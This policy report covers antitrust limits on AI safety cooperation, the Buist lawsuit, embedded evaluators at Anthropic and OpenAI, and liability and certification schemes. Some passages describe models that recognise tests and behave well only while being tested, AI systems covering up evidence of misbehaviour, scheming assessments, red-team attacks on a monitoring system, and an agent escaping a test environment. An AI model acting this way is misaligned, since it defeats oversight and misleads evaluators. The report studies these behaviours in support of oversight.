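| Agreeing to pause | Possibly illegal per se | Binding promises and penalties |

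Competitors learn little about a developer's upcoming products from a report on how its AI agent escaped a test environment, but they can learn a great deal by testing its unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have set this limit because they feared regulators.

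The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some of this work. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that write technical standards. Those that notify the antitrust agencies can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. Joint test design would probably qualify, according to Felstead. The act probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products.

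A safety motive doesn't make an ordinary cartel legal. If two developers agreed not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research, or agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work, courts would probably find the agreement illegal without considering the developers' reasons.

Felstead expects most safety cooperation short of a pause to survive a legal challenge. But a cautious lawyer may still advise a company against joint testing if the benefit is modest and there is a small chance of spending years in court, even when the company would probably win.

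### The coordinated-pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
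4. During the pause, developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step causes most of the legal difficulty, because a developer may have to withdraw a model that passed every test if a competitor's model fails. The safety reason is good, since models built with similar methods may share a capability that one developer's tests missed. But a competition lawyer would see a company withdrawing its product from the market because of a rival's test result.

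Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead works out the legal position of each.

Under voluntary pausing, each company decides for itself whether to pause, without making any promise and under only public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the companies have no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect them to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

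Under a pausing agreement, the companies contract with one another to hire an outside evaluator, report any failure to the other signatories and stop work when one occurs. This version carries the most legal risk, because competitors are agreeing to restrict what they develop and supply. A court could well treat it as illegal per se.

In the third version, each developer signs its own contract with a mutual auditor instead of joining a common contract. The auditor tests everyone's models and tells all the developers when to stop. If the auditor is independent and its tests are objective, the companies would have a respectable argument that a court should judge the arrangement under the rule of reason. But separate contracts don't guarantee that the arrangement is legal. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers,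 even though each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. If every developer signs because it understands that its rivals will sign too, a court may see a single agreement among competitors.

In the fourth version, a law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work, including commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement. How much this matters depends on the companies' incentives. If each would prefer to pause as long as the others did (an assurance game), separate announcements and credible outside inspection might be enough. If each would gain by continuing while the others paused (a prisoner's dilemma), they need promises with penalties, which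 carry the greatest legal risk.

OpenAI's old promise to help a leading competitor raises a similar problem. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the other project's consent to assist it. Felstead thinks a court might see this as two companies agreeing that one will withdraw from the market.

### Whether safety counts as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider the main argument for a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that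 competition was dangerous.

The rule of reason weighs effects on competition, and avoiding a catastrophe isn't obviously one of them. Developers could try to present safety as a competitive benefit by arguing that customers want a safer product that no company can afford to build alone. This argument, which resembles the one about sports leagues, would be more convincing for a short pause to repair a known fault than for a general slowdown.

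Felstead sees some merit in the view that frontier AI is different from engineering, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, but few general counsels would want their company to be the first to litigate the question.

Judges also have a practical reason to be suspicious, because companies could agree to cut research spending simply to save money. In Gan's model, developers under a common rule spend almost nothing on capability research, and a court couldn't tell from the reduced spending alone whether the motive was safety or savings. The terms of the agreement would be better evidence, since a cartel has little use for published triggers, an independent evaluator or a fixed end date.

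### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI arm) in a federal court in northern California. The only claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* is that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing models more slowly (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They seek triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

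The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, whereas price-fixing cases usually centre on secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They quote the essay's claim that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". They also allege some private contact, saying that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

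The companies' own remarks about antitrust law are central to the case. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. According to Stan (2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), the plaintiffs use Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will learn not to ask in public whether their cooperation is lawful.

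The plaintiffs say subscribers pay for a steady stream of improvements, so the same price buys less if the improvements slow down. In the complaint, they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge", and they don't claim that prices rose. As an invented example, suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and an agreed slowdown makes the service worth $1 a month less to each of them. They would lose $120 million in a year, and triple damages would be $360 million, only about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In a case of this size, the companies might therefore worry more about the court order than the money.

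The complaint has several weaknesses:

- **The harm hasn't appeared yet.** The plaintiffs concede that development takes months, so an agreement from September couldn't yet have affected the products on sale. They argue that it had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. METR's later finding that Anthropic was speeding up won't help them.
- **The agreement is vague.** The executives named no speed or date. Altman did commit OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, but a company can do that without slowing down.
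- **The evidence is thin.** Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The working group is potentially more damaging than the public statements, but its members may have discussed only standards and testing.
- **Some of the conduct has legal protection.** The July statement asked the US government to act, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

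When Anthropic decided in November to delay its next training run, it announced the delay as its own decision. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but they could now present the delay as the first sign that the companies were carrying out their agreement.

The plaintiffs don't say the companies' fears are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to companies settling the matter among themselves, but not to regulation or to companies asking for an exemption.

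At the beginning of October, the court had not certified a class and none of the four companies had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

### European and British law

European Union law bans anticompetitive agreements in similar terms, but the treaty includes a general exception. An agreement is allowed if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. A safety argument fits more clearly into this test than into American law, because the parties can present a safer product as progress. But an agreement by every leading developer to pause would be unlikely to leave enough competition. The EU also exempts many joint research agreements in advance, though not those that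 limit output.

The UK has nearly the same ban and the same exception. Its Competition Act also lets a minister exclude agreements from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as the government did for supermarkets during the Covid-19 pandemic. A British minister could therefore permit an AI pause without a new act of parliament. Private lawsuits are less of a threat in the EU and the UK because plaintiffs there can generally recover only their actual losses. But the leading developers are all American, and none of these rules protects them in American courts.

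### Guidance, exemptions or public rules

The proposed remedies differ most in whether they would cover a pause and whether they would stop private lawsuits.

| Remedy | Could it cover a pause? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Partly, by favouring the rule of reason | No |
| Clearance letter from the Justice Department | Yes, if the department agrees | No |
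| Government-approved agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly | It would give companies a defence |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Probably not | Yes, for the sharing |
| Amended research act | Yes, within set conditions | No, but it could limit damages |
| Law that requires a pause | Yes | Largely |

Felstead argues that antitrust policy should accommodate cooperation on safety. In Felstead's account, competition pushes developers to neglect safety, cooperation could correct this, and fear of antitrust law discourages even cooperation that is probably lawful. The quickest remedy would be for the agencies to replace the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. They have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers.

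A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The last answer could leave the company worse off, because it would have drawn attention to its plan without gaining any assurance. Even after a favourable letter, the department can still decide to sue, and so can private plaintiffs.

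Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a special exemption but welcomed agency guidance or prompt review letters. One feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Another recalled industries that had set anticompetitive standards while claiming to protect safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so their answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

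Amodei wants the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them, but an official's presence wouldn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had jointly raised prices, even though they said the government had tacitly approved. The meetings under the White House Accord therefore aren't immune from antitrust law just because the White House arranged the accord.

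The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies if the agreements help national defence, and it gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying them out. Felstead mentions the Act only as a subject for further study. It may be the best existing way for developers to agree lawfully to a joint pause, but only if the president wants one.

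In Congress, the proposals have been narrower. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point in 2026 secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. A 2015 law already exempts companies that share information about cybersecurity threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI that would also cover "assistance" in preventing risks from frontier models. A promise to stop training is hard to describe as information or assistance, so these exemptions would mostly protect cooperation that is already low-risk.

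To cover pauses, Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow restrictions on output that respond to a specific danger. The companies would have to agree on them through a transparent, time-limited process that was open to review. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, and thinks it reasonable for antitrust enforcers to be suspicious of an industry this concentrated.

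Critics doubt the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership. The Trump administration described the request as an attempt to dig a moat (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, but he too questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

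The suspicion has some support. Altman himself said the work could begin without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If most of that work is already lawful, a broad exemption would mainly permit joint limits on development, which a cartel would also want.

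But the suspicion is most reasonable when companies ask for a broad exemption and want to set the pace of development themselves. In 2024, long before the call for a slowdown, Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what existing law allowed, and a company scheming to escape that law would be unlikely to start there. A slowdown would also be a risky way to protect a market position while Chinese developers are only months behind.

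Government regulation would take that decision away from the companies. Felstead writes that if a statute required developers to stop at specified levels of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. One of the Chamber's experts also prefers regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers have shown they don't have the right incentives. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

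## Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

A developer that can't safely show its plans to a rival can show them to an outside assessor. The assessor compares confidential records with what the company has said and publishes conclusions without revealing trade secrets, so rivals and the public can learn whether the developer is keeping its word. An assessor who works quickly also shortens the delay that lets a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model break an agreement undetected.

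Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for admitting outside evaluators. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of what it knows would help criminals or competitors. It therefore gives the evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions about risk.

### Testing, auditing and embedding

Outsiders can test what a model can do by giving it tasks and recording its behavior. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had given outside testers early versions of o3, an older model, as well as the final candidates. Such tests can't show how well the company guards a model or how staff use it before release.

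An audit examines a company's controls and claims. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. An audit can also check a company's written argument that its models are safe.

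Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer, use its internal tools and talk to its staff. Unlike testers with a fixed list of tasks, they can follow up on something nobody thought to put in the brief.

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering. Because METR was assessing the risk from AI agents at work inside the companies, it could consider models that the public had never used.

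### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei said embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). Anthropic announced its terms two days after that story appeared, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

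| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | Mid-November |
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Close to that of an employee | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

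The METR team at Anthropic can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also supplies equipment and office space. Its other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI has divided the work of assessing it among four organisations with different skills, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for looking inside models. Four assessors are less likely than one to overlook a problem, but if each has an agreed scope, they may leave parts of the company unexamined. Delays also matter more than in a slower industry, because a finding about a model is much less useful once the company has replaced that model.

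METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier developers' employees. It says its funding comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and the companies could withdraw that access. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess.

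### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic is the best example so far of what evaluators can learn from inside access. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, so most of the work came before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied staff surveys, data on computing power and headcount, and the scores of released and unreleased models.

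*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic didn't offer.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

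| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

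Most of the team estimated, partly from evidence that isn't public, that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving only 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

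Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail anyway. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

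### What Anthropic had told the public

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the claim to investors on 14 August.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the public wording, though defensible, gave readers no idea how close the estimate was to 2.

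The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

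METR had found problems in the previous risk report too. In February, Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate because the survey sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outsider who saw only that both organizations called the risk very low would have missed how weak the company's argument was.

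### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the gaps clearly without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

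Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a serious concern in a race, since a method that doubles one company's pace could double everyone's. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous rather than just valuable. According to Reuters, the two often overlap, because information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

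Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for the full assessment. The company refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and said the company was still assessing the trade-off.

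Later that day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic will find this request harder to refuse than a request to publish the details, because if a committee reads them in private, rivals will see them only if someone leaks them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Her aim is that other scientists would need to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on hard questions. They could then form their own view and tell good evaluators from bad or overly friendly ones. Other companies would also learn safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which rarely happens now because competitors find it socially and legally hard to share such details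 in private.

Cotra also doubts that outsiders should start by verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because most of these claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Outsiders should first investigate the danger, and only then certify that a company has dealt with it. If so, an evaluator's report that a company follows its safety policy may be weak evidence that the company is safe.

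### An evaluator that can only publish

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because a bank supervisor has the government's authority, while METR has only what Anthropic gives it and can take back. METR can't stop a release, order a repair or fine anyone.

Publication still puts some pressure on the companies. Investors, legislators and rivals read METR's findings, and a committee of Parliament is now pursuing one of them. But publication is slow. METR corrected the August claim almost twelve weeks after it was made, when the models in question were nearly four months old. During a fast takeoff, an evaluator might finish describing one generation of models after the company had started using the next.

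Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit. In METR's favour, it published a critical review of Anthropic in May and got more access in the autumn, so criticism has not ended its access so far. However, it has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

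Companies can also decline an assessment. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. A company that can choose when to be assessed can refuse when it expects poor results.

### Few evaluators for many developers

In 2025, OpenAI named only five outside testers: METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. Two of them are now among OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and METR also works inside Anthropic.

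METR's website lists 27 technical staff. A team of six at Anthropic is more than a fifth of that number, and teams of the same size at all five frontier developers that signed the White House Accord would require 30 people. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to expanding, since METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. People who understand frontier models well enough to assess them are scarce, and the developers also want to hire them.

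When a few evaluators serve all the companies, a mistake in one evaluator's method can mislead several companies at once. The companies also worry about leaks. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar makes sense, but each evaluator would be able to cover fewer companies.

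METR takes its own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work on an unreleased model refer to it only by a code name. It has also had two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive either time, but an organisation that holds the secrets of several frontier developers will attract more capable attackers.

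### Models that recognise a test

Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on safety tests. A model that can detect a test might behave well during it and differently in ordinary use.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 ordinary tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1 of every 1,000 tests. If they ran 200 tests, they would have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with 13 percent if the model couldn't recognise tests.

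Embedding evaluators in a company helps because they can read records of what its models did during real work. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident this way in the summer. But METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models, which might show whether a developer had trained its model to pass the tests, perhaps by accident.

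### Rights of access, shared money and public testers

The most direct way to make evaluators less dependent on the companies is to give them a legal right of entry. Amodei now includes embedded evaluators, along with testing and auditing, among five principles for American legislation. A statute could specify what evaluators may see, limit the reasons for redaction, and stop a company from removing an evaluator whose findings it disliked. It could also require that the redacted evidence be sent to a second evaluator or a legislative committee, so that someone outside could check the first evaluator's judgement.

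Developers reasonably object that a right of entry would expose their secrets to more people and make leaks more likely. Someone would also have to decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the legal standard were too strict, only two or three organisations could meet it, but if it were too loose, companies could choose a lenient evaluator, which is also a risk with plans for licensed certifiers.

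Pooled funding would keep companies from choosing their own evaluators. Every developer could pay into one fund, and an independent board could assign evaluators to companies. This would help most with commercial auditors and less with METR, which already refuses the companies' money. It wouldn't give evaluators access to files that a company wanted to withhold. The board would also become powerful, because an evaluator it disliked might not survive, and developers would have strong reason to seek influence over the board.

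Governments can also test models themselves. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), an exchange in the British Parliament, the government said on 3 December that its AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment and has a strong relationship with Anthropic. The institute will also publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Common standards would make evaluators' findings easier to compare. A public institute can keep secrets under official rules and doesn't need donors, but unless the law requires testing, it depends on the companies' consent as much as METR does.

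A government tester also has its own interests. Its government may want to use the same models for intelligence and military work, or want its national companies to stay ahead, and either could make the tester slow to publish bad news. Private evaluators would be a useful check on it, but they are less independent than they appear because the British institute is already one of METR's donors.

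## Certification, liability and insurance

Outside evaluators can report that a developer is careless, but they can't penalize it financially. Courts, certifiers and insurers might be able to charge a developer for the danger it creates, or reward it for reducing that danger, without a central regulator. In Gan's terms, this would reduce the hazard externality but not change the contest.

### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

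Under tort law, people can sue a company whose carelessness injures them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) calls this America's default way of governing frontier AI, although courts and legislatures haven't settled which harms it covers. A company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them, even if no one prescribes how.

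That reason weakens once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Now suppose a $3 billion precaution would halve the risk. Society would save $5 billion in expected harm, but the company would save only $500 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

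| Company's worth | What it expects to pay | Share of the harm it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |

Liability therefore works better with a few rich developers than with many small ones. But even the richest company in the table ignores nine-tenths of the harm, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts left to award damages. For smaller harms, such as a break-in at another company's servers, the incentive to prevent them remains intact.

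Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024) proposes a partial remedy. When an accident does limited harm but could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose the company in the example has a 10 percent chance of such a near miss each year. If courts charged it $90 billion each time, it would expect to pay another $9 billion a year, which would close the gap. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, and a near miss may cause hardly any loss. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which they now sometimes disclose voluntarily.

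### Ball's proposal

Ball mainly objects to lawsuits over what customers do with a model. A phone company doesn't owe damages to the victims of a swindler who used its lines, and AI can be misused in far more ways than a telephone. Such lawsuits would also have judges and juries without expertise write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the US compensation program for vaccine injuries.

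Ball would replace these lawsuits with a voluntary bargain:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private standards bodies. They must have technical skill and be independent of the industry.
2. A developer may apply to any of these bodies for certification. The body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. Certification protects the developer from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
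4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can also withdraw it if the developer doesn't meet the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

The protection doesn't cover a developer's own accidents. If a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people, victims could still sue. Ball also suggests that legislators could limit the protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million.

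A voluntary scheme like this has the same weakness as liability, because the protection is worth only as much as the company would otherwise have expected to pay. Suppose a customer's misuse would cause the $10 trillion harm. Protection from those claims is worth $1 billion to the company, so a certifier that demanded $3 billion of precautions would get no applicants unless certification also helped to win customers. Ball expects it to help, since businesses in regulated industries want suppliers with a good reputation.

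Ball sees the small number of frontier developers as an advantage, because a government can keep track of a few companies without hiring many more officials. But the scheme needs several certifiers, so that they can try different methods and keep one another's costs down.

### Regulatory markets

Ball drew heavily on an older idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. An early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), describes private regulators that compete to sell their services to AI companies. The government licenses them and sets the outcomes they must achieve. A company can choose and switch regulators, but it can't go without one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but aren't supposed to compete on how well they achieve the public's goals.

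In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) give two reasons for not leaving the details to existing standards bodies. First, the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, calls for a company to adopt a policy, set objectives and assess its impacts, but the company decides all the technical details. Second, private committees, staffed largely by the industry's own engineers, would be making political choices. Engineers could write standards for steam boilers without much public oversight because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about what counts as a biased algorithm, and Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to settle such questions.

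Setting outcomes for regulators to meet works best when failures are common enough to count. Suppose one regulator's clients have a combined 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a laxer regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. The laxer regulator's clients would still have a 95 percent chance of causing no catastrophe in five years. A government would therefore need another measure, such as how many deliberately planted flaws each regulator finds.

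### What legislators made of the idea

California came closest to trying Ball's bargain. The first version of its bill SB 813, in March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee concluded in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that certification would bring near-total immunity from claims for injury and property damage, and that only intentional misconduct would remove it. This immunity went well beyond Ball's proposal because it also protected businesses using a certified model and covered accidents as well as misuse.

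The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the bill's immunity would prevent the family from suing the company or the software's developer. The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence.

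The bill stalled that year. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was a fellow there. Fathom planned to return in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By July 2026 the protection was gone. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version with a seven-member standards commission. The California Chamber of Commerce said the commission couldn't possibly have expertise in every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission either.

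| Measure | What it does | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Has a state agency designate expert verification bodies, which developers may choose to use | Signed in September 2026 |
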